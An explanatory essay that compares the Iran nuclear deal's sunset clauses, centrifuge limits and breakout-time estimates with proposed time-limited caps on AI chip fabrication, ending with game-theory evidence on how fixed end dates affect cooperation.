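# Sunset Clauses in the Iran Nuclear Deal and Time-Limited Caps on Chip Fabrication

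## What the Iran deal limited and what a chip fabrication cap would limit

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), better known as the Iran nuclear deal, is an agreement that Iran reached in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, chiefly on uranium enrichment, and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions. Many of the limits had sunset clauses, which end a limit on a set date unless the parties act to keep it. Most were set to end between 8 and 15 years into the deal, and critics argued that the sunset clauses would make a later expansion of Iran's nuclear programme legitimate.

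Anyone drafting a fabrication cap would face a similar choice. Such a cap would be an agreed limit on how many AI accelerators (chips built for training and running AI models), or how much computing power, the world's chip factories may produce in a year. Some researchers who fear advanced AI have proposed caps to slow its development, but no government has adopted one. Enrichment plants and chip factories (fabs) are both large, specialised facilities whose output has ordinary civilian uses and could also serve a dangerous one, but they differ a good deal in what there is to count.

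### Enrichment and breakout time

Mined uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the lighter form that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment means raising that share. Iran does this with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin a uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift outward, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many in cascades, with each stage passing its richer gas to the next.

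Fuel for a typical power reactor needs only a few percent uranium-235, and the deal held Iran to 3.67 percent. A bomb needs about 90 percent, according to *Parsing the Iran Deal* (Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues, 2015), a Carnegie Endowment analysis that weighed the agreement without giving a final verdict. The same centrifuges can produce both, because an operator can feed fuel-grade gas back in and enrich it to weapons grade. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 3.67 percent has about 26. Making reactor fuel therefore removes about four-fifths of the uranium-238 that must be removed to make bomb material.

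Breakout time is the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *Understanding the JCPOA*, a guide from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supported the deal, puts that amount at roughly 25 kilograms enriched above 90 percent. The estimate covers only the material, and turning it into a working weapon would take longer. Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the deal, and the new limits extended it to about twelve months.

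The estimate depends on how much enriching a country's centrifuges can do, how much enriched uranium it already holds, and how highly enriched that uranium is. The JCPOA limited all three, since a limit on only one would leave a way around it. A country with few centrifuges still has a head start if it holds a large stockpile of reactor fuel. A country with no stockpile can make up the time if it has thousands of advanced centrifuges, which have several times the output of Iran's first model, the IR-1.

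The parties never settled whether Iran had a right to enrich uranium. Iranian leaders cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives its members an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Western officials replied that the treaty does not mention enrichment. The negotiators bargained over quantities instead.

### What each side gave

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed in 2015, of which some 10,200 were enriching uranium. Under the deal it could keep 6,104, all of them IR-1s, and could use only 5,060 of those to enrich uranium, at its main plant at Natanz. The others went into storage under the seal of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, including roughly 1,000 IR-2ms, an advanced model that experts thought was three to five times as efficient as the IR-1. Iran also agreed to stop enriching at Fordow, a fortified underground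 site, and to cut its enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. The Arms Control Association estimated that 300 kilograms, enriched further, would supply about a quarter of the material for one weapon. At that ratio, the old stockpile would have supplied enough for about eight weapons.

The deal also limited plutonium, the other route to a bomb. Iran's unfinished reactor at Arak, as first designed, would have made enough plutonium for about two bombs a year. Iran agreed to fill the channels of the reactor's core with cement and rebuild the reactor to a design that would make far less.

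In return, the other parties lifted sanctions once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which has the text attached. Under these terms, the Council would end seven earlier resolutions against Iran. The EU would reopen banking, insurance, shipping, and oil and gas trade with Iran. The United States would stop applying its sanctions on much the same sectors and allow the sale of passenger aircraft to Iran.

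The resolution also contained a procedure called snapback, which let one party to the deal restore UN sanctions without facing a veto. If any participant state complained, the Security Council would have to vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. If the vote failed, which a single permanent member could ensure with a veto, the old sanctions would return after 30 days. Iran stated on the record that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its commitments.

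### How AI accelerators are made

A fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. Lithography machines use light to project each layer's pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the lithography machines that use it. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and gives it a name such as "5 nanometre" or "3 nanometre". Newer nodes put more computing power on each wafer. The finished wafer is cut into dies, the small rectangles that do the calculating.

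An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and supply it with data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the logic and memory into a single unit. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that memory grew from 52 to 63 percent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic dies stayed near 13 or 14 percent.

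Very few firms can do any of this. Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. According to the draft's notes, perhaps two or three plants supported the node then used for most AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce high-bandwidth memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale. China has a domestic supply chain, which Scher and colleagues describe as emerging.

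This concentration is the main reason people think a fabrication cap could work, since inspectors would have only a handful of sites to watch. The most important of those sites are in Taiwan, whose status China disputes. Iran bargained over plants it owned, whereas a fabrication cap would bind private companies that sell to customers in many countries.

### Wafers, chips or computing power

Wafers are the simplest thing to count. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose that chipmakers log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would check against factory output and shipping records. But AI uses only a small part of the supply of advanced wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* puts the share of the four leading AI chip designers at about 11 percent of leading-edge capacity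 in 2024 and 2025, with the rest going to smartphones, PCs, networking chips and other products. A cap on all advanced wafers would therefore fall mostly on products that nobody wants to restrict. It also might not hold AI back, because AI companies could outbid phone makers for the wafers still allowed. From an 11 percent share, they could expand about ninefold before wafers ran out, although limited memory and packaging would stop them sooner.

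Counting finished accelerators avoids that problem. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could tell them from other chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI models. Memory and packaging plants seem like better places to count them than logic fabs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 percent of TSMC-style advanced packaging and of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so almost everything that passes through those plants is for AI. The weakness of a chip count is that chips differ in power, so a company allowed to make a million of them would have every reason to make each one as powerful as it could.

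A cap could instead limit total computing power, measured in the MIRI draft's H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 accelerator. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a "total processing performance" of 15,840, and dividing any other chip's score by 15,840 gives its size in H100-equivalents. A ceiling of one million units would then allow a million H100s, or 400,000 chips that were each two and a half times as fast. Scher and colleagues use the unit to decide which groups of chips inspectors must monitor, and they accept that it leaves out memory, which they consider less important than speed. It seems the best of the three measures for a production cap, though inspectors would need to know how each new design performs as well as how many chips leave the plant.

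The JCPOA's negotiators dealt with the same difficulty. They first limited the number of IR-1 centrifuges. For the period when Iran could start adding advanced models, they held total enrichment capacity constant instead, so Iran would have to remove seven IR-1s for each new machine with seven times an IR-1's output.

### New chips and chips already in use

A fabrication cap would limit how many chips factories make each year, but would not affect the chips that data centres already have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced about 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. New chips are far easier to control because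 they are all made at known plants.

Annual production and the world's stock of chips are connected because chips wear out or become obsolete. If fabs make a constant number of chips each year and each chip lasts a fixed number of years, the stock settles at annual production multiplied by chip lifetime. Scher and colleagues say an AI chip usually lasts only a few years. If it lasts five, production of about four million a year would keep the stock near its present size, and lower production would shrink it slowly. Owners could delay the effect by running old chips for longer, and probably would if new ones were scarce.

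The deal limited Iran's production of enriched uranium and capped its stockpile at 300 kilograms, so Iran had to ship out or dilute the surplus. A fabrication cap by itself would not limit the stock of chips already made. It would also leave the fabs standing, and a government that quit the agreement could run them at full capacity again.

### Production in the MIRI draft

Production caps are rare even among proposals for strict AI treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found caps in two. In one of these, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that governments set national quotas for high-performance AI chips, license the manufacturers, and adjust the quotas over time. They model these quotas partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled substances and OPEC's oil output targets.

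The other is MIRI's draft of November 2025. It mainly prohibits very large training runs, the computations that create new AI models, and this ban is meant to last until the danger has passed. Fabs could keep making AI chips under monitoring. Inspectors would track each chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to its installation in a declared data centre, and production would halt at any plant where this tracking was not feasible. The draft is stricter about factory equipment, which could not be transferred without the consent of the treaty's Executive Council. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip matters for a few years, but a country that joined the treaty, built up a chip industry and then withdrew could keep producing chips for many years.

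The cap is optional. The Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", at a level that lets owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The limits are meant to prevent a build-up that would give a departing country a quick route to superintelligence, which the draft also calls breakout. At first the Council would consist of the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. If the two countries did not agree on a limit, the draft's default would therefore be no ceiling, and fabs could make as many chips as inspectors could track.

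MIRI's researchers also considered a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. The proposal appears in the notes to a closely related draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. A ban would forgo any benefits the chips could have brought, and inspectors would still have to visit fabs to confirm that they were making only other kinds of chip.

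The fabrication cap is still only a proposal. US export controls restrict who may buy AI chips and chipmaking equipment, but not how many the world makes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (September 2026) reported that President Trump had rejected even a slower pace of frontier AI development, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. The market is also pushing towards more production. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes customers competing for scarce 3-nanometre capacity and a packaging shortage that has spread to production equipment.

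If governments agreed on a cap, they could set its duration in one of four ways. A fixed term would end the cap on a date written into the treaty. A cap with no end date would continue until the parties agreed to remove it. A milestone rule would lift the cap once advanced AI had passed a stated test of whether its developers can make it act as intended, known as an alignment milestone. Under periodic renewal, the parties would decide at set intervals whether to extend, adjust or drop the cap.

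## Which limits in the Iran deal expired, and when

The JCPOA's limits were to end in stages between October 2020 and January 2041, though a few duties had no end date. The deal's *Annex I* contains the limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Resolution 2231, which the UN Security Council passed on 20 July 2015, contains the restrictions on trade in arms, missiles and nuclear equipment.

The parties agreed to the dates below in 2015. Many were moot by the time they arrived, because the United States left the deal in May 2018 and Iran began exceeding its limits a year later.

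### Two starting dates

The parties counted years from two days, Adoption Day and Implementation Day. Under E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Annex V*, the deal came into effect on Adoption Day, 90 days after the Security Council endorsed it. On Implementation Day, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps, and sanctions relief began. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* (2022) dates Adoption Day to 18 October 2015 and Implementation Day to 16 January 2016.

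The UN restrictions ran from Adoption Day in October 2015 and the nuclear limits from Implementation Day in January 2016, so a ten-year limit could end in October 2025 or January 2026. Published timelines sometimes use the wrong start date. The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*, an explainer from the US Institute of Peace, lists the end of Resolution 2231 under January 2026, three months after the date set in the resolution.

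| Year | Date | Counted from | What was to end or begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | October 2020 | Adoption Day | End of the UN embargo on major arms sales to Iran and on arms exports from Iran; end of UN travel bans |
| 8 | October 2023 | Adoption Day | End of UN restrictions on ballistic missile work and missile technology; end of UN asset freezes |
| 8 | January 2024 | Implementation Day | Iran may start making IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges without rotors, up to 200 of each a year |
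| 8½ | July 2024 | Implementation Day | Iran may test up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s |
| 10 | October 2025 | Adoption Day | End of Resolution 2231, including UN approval of nuclear imports; end of Security Council consideration of Iran's programme |
| 10 | January 2026 | Implementation Day | End of the ceiling of 5,060 IR-1s; end of the ban on other enrichment methods, such as lasers; Iran may make complete IR-6s and IR-8s |
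| 15 | January 2031 | Implementation Day | End of the 3.67 percent enrichment limit, the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and the ban on enrichment at Fordow; end of the bans on new heavy-water reactors and on reprocessing spent fuel |
| 20 | January 2036 | Implementation Day | End of special monitoring of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows |
| 25 | January 2041 | Implementation Day | End of special monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |
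| None | No end date | – | Pledge never to acquire nuclear weapons; ban on specified bomb-design work; early notice of new nuclear facilities; export of Arak's spent fuel |

Most of the UN restrictions could have ended sooner if the IAEA had reached its broader conclusion, the finding that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use. The arms and missile restrictions would have ended on the day the IAEA reported that finding. States would have had to give ten working days' notice for nuclear imports instead of waiting for the Security Council's approval. The enrichment limits in Annex I could expire only on fixed dates.

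The Joint Commission, which oversaw the deal and included all its parties, could also recommend that the Security Council change how long the UN restrictions lasted. It could do so only by consensus, so Iran could block any extension.

### What ended at each stage

The Iran Primer records that the arms embargo lapsed in October 2020 and the missile restrictions in October 2023, both on schedule. The missile restrictions were weaker than the embargo. The Security Council only "called upon" Iran not to work on ballistic missiles designed to be capable of carrying nuclear weapons, though it did order other states not to trade missile technology with Iran without the Council's approval.

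If no party had used snapback by October 2025, every provision of Resolution 2231 was to end that month and the Security Council was to take Iran's nuclear programme off its agenda. The snapback procedure was part of the resolution, so it would have expired three months before the ceiling on centrifuges and more than five years before the limits on stockpile and enrichment level. If Iran had broken those limits after snapback expired, the other parties could not have restored UN sanctions without risking a veto.

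The largest change was due in January 2031. Iran could then have enriched uranium to any level, stockpiled any amount of it and built enrichment plants outside Natanz, as long as it stayed under ordinary IAEA inspection. It could also have reprocessed spent reactor fuel to separate plutonium, although it had said that it "does not intend" to do so after the 15 years.

Some monitoring was to last longer than the limits. Until 2036, inspectors would count every centrifuge rotor tube (the part that spins) and bellows (a flexible joint in the rotor). Until 2041, they would follow all uranium ore concentrate to the plant that converts it for enrichment. To enrich in secret during those years, Iran would have needed hidden supplies of both centrifuge parts and uranium.

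The broadest permanent duty is in the main text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015), where Iran pledged never to "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Annex I also banned, with no end date, work that could help to design a bomb. The ban covered computer models of nuclear explosive devices, as well as certain detonation systems, diagnostic cameras and neutron sources. Iran also agreed to send the Arak reactor's spent fuel abroad for as long as the reactor ran, and to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear facility as soon as Iran decided to build one, under a rule called modified Code 3.1.

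The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016) also lists the Additional Protocol as permanent. The protocol gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to sites that a country has not declared. "Permanent" slightly overstates Iran's commitment, which was only to apply the protocol provisionally and to seek its parliament's ratification in year 8. Ratification would have made the protocol permanent.

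None of the permanent duties limited how much uranium Iran could enrich. According to the main text, once the deal had been successfully implemented, Iran's programme would be treated like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons.

### How enrichment was to grow after year 8

The parties expected Iran's programme to grow gradually rather than stand still until 2031 and then expand all at once. The main text describes a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial enrichment programme, and Annex I contains the first steps.

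For eight and a half years, Iran could do only small-scale research on advanced centrifuges. It could test one IR-5, an IR-4 cascade of up to ten machines, and small groups of the newer IR-6 and IR-8. In the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, welded pipes had to recombine the enriched and depleted gas. Iran's engineers could learn how well the machines worked but could not keep any enriched uranium from them.

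From the end of year 8, Iran could make up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, but without rotors, so they could not enrich uranium. Half a year later, it could test up to 30 of each model. After year 10, it could make complete centrifuges at the same rate. It would store them above ground at Natanz, under IAEA monitoring, until it needed them under its enrichment plan.

Iran submitted that plan to the IAEA as a separate document, and the parties kept it confidential. US officials told reporters that they had briefed interested members of Congress on its substance. The Associated Press' *Document shows less limits on Iran nuke work* (2016) first made the plan's contents public in July of that year, after a diplomat gave the text to its writer, George Jahn. Two weeks later, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group on nuclear proliferation,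 quoted the plan section by section in *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016). Davenport's *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (2016) reported that Iran then asked the IAEA to review how it protects sensitive information, and that the IAEA denied leaking the document.

Under the plan, Iran would take IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges out of storage at the beginning of year 11, start enriching with them, and gradually replace its IR-1s with these better machines. Capacity would rise at a roughly steady rate for three years, until Iran had 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s at the end of year 13. Iran would continue testing IR-6s and IR-8s in groups of up to 30. In the second half of year 12, it would move to one full cascade of each, with up to 150 IR-6s and 84 IR-8s.

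It is not entirely clear when year 11 was meant to start. The tenth year after Implementation Day ended in January 2026, when the ceiling of 5,060 IR-1s expired, so year 11 should have begun then. The Associated Press and the Institute for Science and International Security both put the start of the growth in 2027, but that would leave a year with neither the old ceiling nor the new schedule, so January 2026 seems more likely. On that count, year 13 would end in January 2029.

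The plan stopped at the end of year 13. Ernest Moniz, then US energy secretary, told the Associated Press that Iran could install any number of advanced centrifuges after that. The institute read Annex I a little more strictly. It thought the limit of 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year would continue through year 15, but it found no limit on IR-2ms or IR-4s.

The institute also worried that Iran might speed up the schedule on its own, because the deal calls the plan a set of "voluntary commitments". The word "voluntary" probably matters less than it seems to, because the main text calls everything both sides promised "voluntary measures", and under Annex I the IAEA would check each year that Iran was following the plan.

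### Machine numbers and machine capacity

The ceiling of 2,500 to 3,500 machines was lower than the earlier ceiling of 5,060, but it allowed much more enrichment. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, or SWU, and rate a centrifuge by the SWU it performs in a year. The plan treated an IR-1 as performing about 1 SWU a year. The IR-1's real output was probably lower, and Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* estimates about 0.8 SWU a year in a cascade.

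The table below uses the plan's figure for the IR-1 and the institute's figures for the other models.

| Model | SWU a year, in a cascade | Machines needed to match 5,060 IR-1s | Capacity of 5,060 machines, in SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 1 | 5,060 | 5,060 |
| IR-2m | 3.7 | about 1,370 | about 18,700 |
| IR-4 | 3.8 | about 1,330 | about 19,200 |
| IR-6 | 6.5 (estimate) | about 780 | about 32,900 |
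| IR-8 | 13 (estimate) | about 390 | about 65,800 |

If the JCPOA had capped only the number of centrifuges, at 5,060, Iran could have multiplied its enrichment capacity by 13 by replacing IR-1s with IR-8s. The deal held capacity down in the first decade because it also required all of the centrifuges to be IR-1s. The IR-8 figure is the least certain in the table because Iran had not yet fed uranium into an IR-8 in 2016, so the institute used 80 percent of the model's theoretical output.

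For years 11 to 13, the number of new centrifuges Iran could install depended on their output, as measured by the IAEA. Iran could have 3,500 if each produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each produced 5 or more. Between those points, the permitted number fell as output rose. Total capacity would have been about the same at both thresholds, 12,600 SWU a year at the lower and 12,500 at the higher. Iran would have had between a third and a half fewer centrifuges than in 2016, but about two and a half times the capacity. This method is much like counting chips in H100-equivalents.

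The formula let Iran keep 2,500 machines however far the output of each rose above 5 SWU, so a model that reached 6 SWU would have brought the total to 15,000 SWU. The institute thought this gave Iran a reason to make its rotors spin faster, which would be difficult but achievable. A different clause adjusted the number of machines every eight months if their measured output changed. That clause might have kept the total from rising, but it is unclear which rule would have prevailed.

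The institute reported that Iran intended to expand quickly after year 13, to 100,000 SWU a year, almost 20 times the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s. That would take about 27,000 IR-2ms. Iran still had to do all its enrichment at Natanz until 2031, but this would not have limited it much. *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, an analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the plant was designed to hold 50,000 centrifuges.

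### Breakout time in the first decade

The 12-month estimate for the first ten years came from the US government, which assumed that Iran would use its 5,060 IR-1s and start with 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

The Institute for Science and International Security estimated a breakout time of seven months because it expected Iran to reinstall its stored IR-2ms if it decided to break out. A rough calculation agrees. About 1,000 IR-2ms at 3.7 SWU each would add 3,700 SWU to the existing 5,060, increasing capacity by a factor of about 1.73 and cutting 12 months to just under seven. The Arms Control Association was less worried about the stored machines because Iran also had to remove the pipes, valves and pumps that connected them. The calculation leaves out the time needed to reconnect everything, so seven months is probably near the low end.

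### Breakout time at year 13

Here the published estimates conflict, and the range runs from more than a year to almost nothing.

The Arms Control Association made the most optimistic projection in its August 2015 guide, writing that Iran's total capacity would stay equal to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges through year 13. Iran would have to retire old machines to make room for new ones, and breakout time would remain above 12 months.

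The enrichment plan, which became public a year later, contradicts this. Under its exchange rule, any IR-1s still running in years 11 to 13 would reduce the number of new machines Iran could install, but the plan still raised total capacity from 5,060 to about 12,500 SWU a year. Moniz did not dispute that breakout time would fall after year 10. He told the Associated Press that the administration had made clear its one-year minimum applied to the first ten years.

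The Associated Press calculated that the new machines would cut breakout time to six months or less. Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, replied that the government did not believe breakout time would halve by year 11. Both statements can be true if capacity grew steadily, as the plan required. Capacity would have reached about 7,500 SWU at the end of year 11, which implies a breakout time of about eight months, and 12,500 SWU by the end of year 13, which implies just under five months.

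The institute's own estimate of breakout time at the end of year 13 was four months, down from the six it had estimated in August 2015. It added the full cascades of IR-6s and IR-8s to the 12,500 SWU, for a total of about 14,600, roughly three times the capacity of 2016. The plan's wording suggests that the 12,500 may already have included those two cascades, in which case the estimate would again be close to five months. The institute acknowledged that dividing 12 months by the growth in capacity may understate breakout time.

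The Bipartisan Policy Center expected breakout time to drop from 12 months to about 10 weeks starting in year 13. It did not have the enrichment plan, so it worked from the number of centrifuges that Annex I let Iran make. It treated each year's production of 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s as equal to 4,400 IR-1s, so five years would add the equivalent of 22,000 IR-1s to the original 5,060. Under the plan, however, Iran could run only one full cascade of each model by the end of year 13. The estimate seems too short because most of the machines it counted would still have been in storage.

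President Obama gave the lowest figure. In April 2015, before the negotiators had finished the text, he told NPR that by years 13 to 15 Iran's breakout time could have "shrunk almost down to zero". In the same interview he said the deal assured a breakout time of at least a year for 13 to 15 years. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, and neither matches the plan.

The best estimate for year 13 seems to be four to five months, because it is based on the numbers of machines that Iran and the six powers had agreed on.

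### Breakout time at year 15 and after

Estimates for year 15 are much rougher because, after year 13, Iran could add as many IR-2ms and IR-4s as it was able to build, and nobody knew how many that would be. The Arms Control Association expected breakout time to shorten in years 14 and 15 but stay longer than the two to three months of 2015.

It gave the 300-kilogram stockpile limit as part of the reason. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into reaching reactor grade, and with only 300 kilograms in stock Iran would have had to do much of that work during the breakout. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that to break out in four weeks, Iran would need the equivalent of 65,000 IR-1 centrifuges with a 300-kilogram stockpile, but only about 30,000 with 1,800 kilograms.

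The stockpile limit was due to end in January 2031. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that even 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges could produce 1,500 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in a year, enough to bring the stockpile to 1,800 kilograms by the end of year 16. It concluded that breakout time would then be less than three weeks. At the capacity planned for the end of year 13, Iran could have produced the same amount in about five months.

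The three-week figure also depends on Iran having the equivalent of at least 35,000 IR-1s by then. The deal would have allowed that, but Iran might not have managed it. The IR-4 had not worked well, and the Institute for Science and International Security thought its carbon-fibre bellows were prone to cracking. Moniz told the Senate in July 2015 that Iran was unlikely to be ready to deploy advanced centrifuges in ten years. The institute also thought that Iran might delay or drop the expansion because buying enriched uranium abroad would almost certainly be cheaper.

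## The case for limits with no end date

Some of the deal's critics worried more about what Iran could do while following the rules than about cheating. Four months before the parties finished the text, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress that Iran could get the bomb by violating the deal, or "by keeping the deal" and waiting about a decade for nearly all the limits to expire (*Netanyahu Speech*, 2015). He thought the second was the greater danger.

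### Complying and waiting

A state can keep its sanctions relief by complying for ten or fifteen years, then expand lawfully once the limits end. If it cheats instead, it must hide its work from inspectors and may lose the relief if they find it. Netanyahu said that Iran's Supreme Leader openly planned for 190,000 centrifuges, ten times the number Iran had in 2015. With that many, he said, Iran could make the fuel for a whole arsenal within weeks, "with full international legitimacy".

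David Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, made a more technical version of the argument to the US Senate. Albright was president of the Institute for Science and International Security, which, like him, took no position on whether to support the deal. Negotiators told him that Iran had announced its expansion plans during the talks. Albright thought that once the limit on enrichment level ended too, after year 15, breakout time could shrink to days. Iran might then finish the material for one or two bombs before inspectors still in the country noticed. Long-lasting inspections would therefore be much less useful once the limits on capacity had ended.

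He also doubted that the United States would be as well placed to respond in ten years as it was in 2015. North Korea had agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in 1994. Ten years later it had renounced that agreement and was building weapons, and Washington had lost its leverage.

Albright wanted Congress to declare that the deal did not amount to approval of a large enrichment programme, and that any uranium enriched above five percent would be inconsistent with the deal's intent, whenever Iran produced it. He did not ask for permanent limits. A declaration would have been much easier than reopening the negotiations, but it would have been only an American statement. Iran could have answered by pointing to the deal's promise that it would eventually be treated as an ordinary NPT member.

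### The argument for permanence in 2026

The same dispute returned when the Trump administration and Iran discussed a new deal during a war in 2026. In February, Washington had demanded a deal that would never expire, but by April, according to press reports, the two sides were arguing over whether to ban enrichment for 20 years or five. Brookings' *Avoid any temporary deal on Iran’s nukes*, a commentary published that month, argues that both time limits were a mistake and that the restrictions should be permanent.

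One reason given for limits with no end date is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is permanent. It was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons for good, and it has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy thought in 1963 that a couple of dozen countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. But the NPT is a stronger precedent for a permanent ban on weapons, which the JCPOA already contained, than for a permanent limit on enrichment, which the NPT does not mention. The NPT also began with a term of 25 years, and its members made it permanent only in 1995.

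Brookings also argues that an end date assumes Iran's government will have become more moderate by then, which nobody can predict. Netanyahu and Albright said much the same in 2015, and Albright recalled that people had confidently forecast a friendlier Iran ten to fifteen years earlier. This seems right, but negotiators might also accept an end date without expecting Iran to moderate, because they could not get a later one.

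An end date also implies permission after it passes. Iranian hardliners could take it as confirmation that Iran may one day pursue a nuclear bomb, and Saudi Arabia could conclude that it needs a nuclear option of its own.

The commentary is less strict about quantities. It would let Iran do a small amount of low-level enrichment immediately, under full inspection, in exchange for limits that never expire. It also concedes that the 2015 agreement gained time, and that Trump might have tried to extend the deadlines rather than leave the deal in 2018.

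Netanyahu wanted the limits to stay until Iran stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening to destroy Israel, so even his proposal was not quite permanent. In MIRI's draft treaty on AI, Scher and colleagues similarly propose halting the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe, which they think could take decades. A few people go further. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a survey of ways to end such agreements, Finke (2026) cites a proposal by Aguirre never to develop AI beyond certain levels of capability, which would leave no reason for an end date.

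### Why a known last year can undo a cap

If a party complies with a limit and waits for it to expire, the problems come after it ends. Game theory suggests that a known end date could also cause problems while the limit is still in force.

Suppose two countries agree to cap AI chip production for exactly four years. Each year, each country either keeps the cap or breaks it, then learns what the other did. The points below show what one country gets in a year. They come from a laboratory game that the economist Pedro Dal Bó used in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005).

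| | The other country keeps the cap | The other country breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cap | 65 | 10 |
| Break the cap | 100 | 35 |

In any single year, a country does better by breaking the cap, whatever the other does. It gets 100 points instead of 65 if the other keeps the cap, and 35 instead of 10 if the other breaks it. Yet both do better if they both keep the cap, for 65 points each, than if they both break it, for 35 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation between parties who cannot force each other to keep an agreement.

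When the game repeats, a country that cheats this year can expect retaliation next year. But no year follows year 4, so both countries break the cap then. In year 3, both know this will happen whatever they do, so they gain nothing by complying and break the cap that year too. The same reasoning applies to year 2 and then to year 1. Each country ends up with 140 points over the four years instead of 260. Game theorists call this backward induction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that it leaves defection at every stage as the only stable outcome.

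Now suppose the cap has no end date, but each year there is a three in four chance that it continues for another year. It still lasts four years on average. Suppose also that each country will keep the cap until the other breaks it, and will then break it every year. A country that keeps the cap can expect 260 points. A country that breaks it in the first year gets 100 points that year and 35 in each later year. There are three later years on average, so it can expect 205 points. Keeping the cap now earns more points than breaking it. With these point values, this holds as long as the yearly chance of continuing is above about 54 percent. The cap could still fail, because if each country expects the other to break it, both will.

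Dal Bó tested this on people playing for money. They cooperated 9 percent of the time in one-round games, and 38 percent of the time when each round had a three in four chance of leading to another. He also ran games with a fixed number of rounds, equal to the average length of the open-ended ones. Players cooperated less in the fixed games from the first round on, and by the last round they cooperated about as rarely as in the one-round games. So the end date mattered, although 38 percent is still a low rate.

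### When the last-year argument fails

How closely people follow backward induction depends on the length of the game. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined data from five earlier experiments with a new one. In the earlier experiments, players almost never cooperated in the first round of two-round games, and seldom did in four-round games, where they cooperated less with practice. First-round cooperation rose with practice only in games of eight or ten rounds. Players gradually learned to cooperate until a certain round and then defect. After that, the first defection came earlier with experience, though sometimes very slowly. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays.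 Players defected earlier and earlier for about a week, but then the shift stopped because around 40 percent of them kept cooperating even when it cost them.

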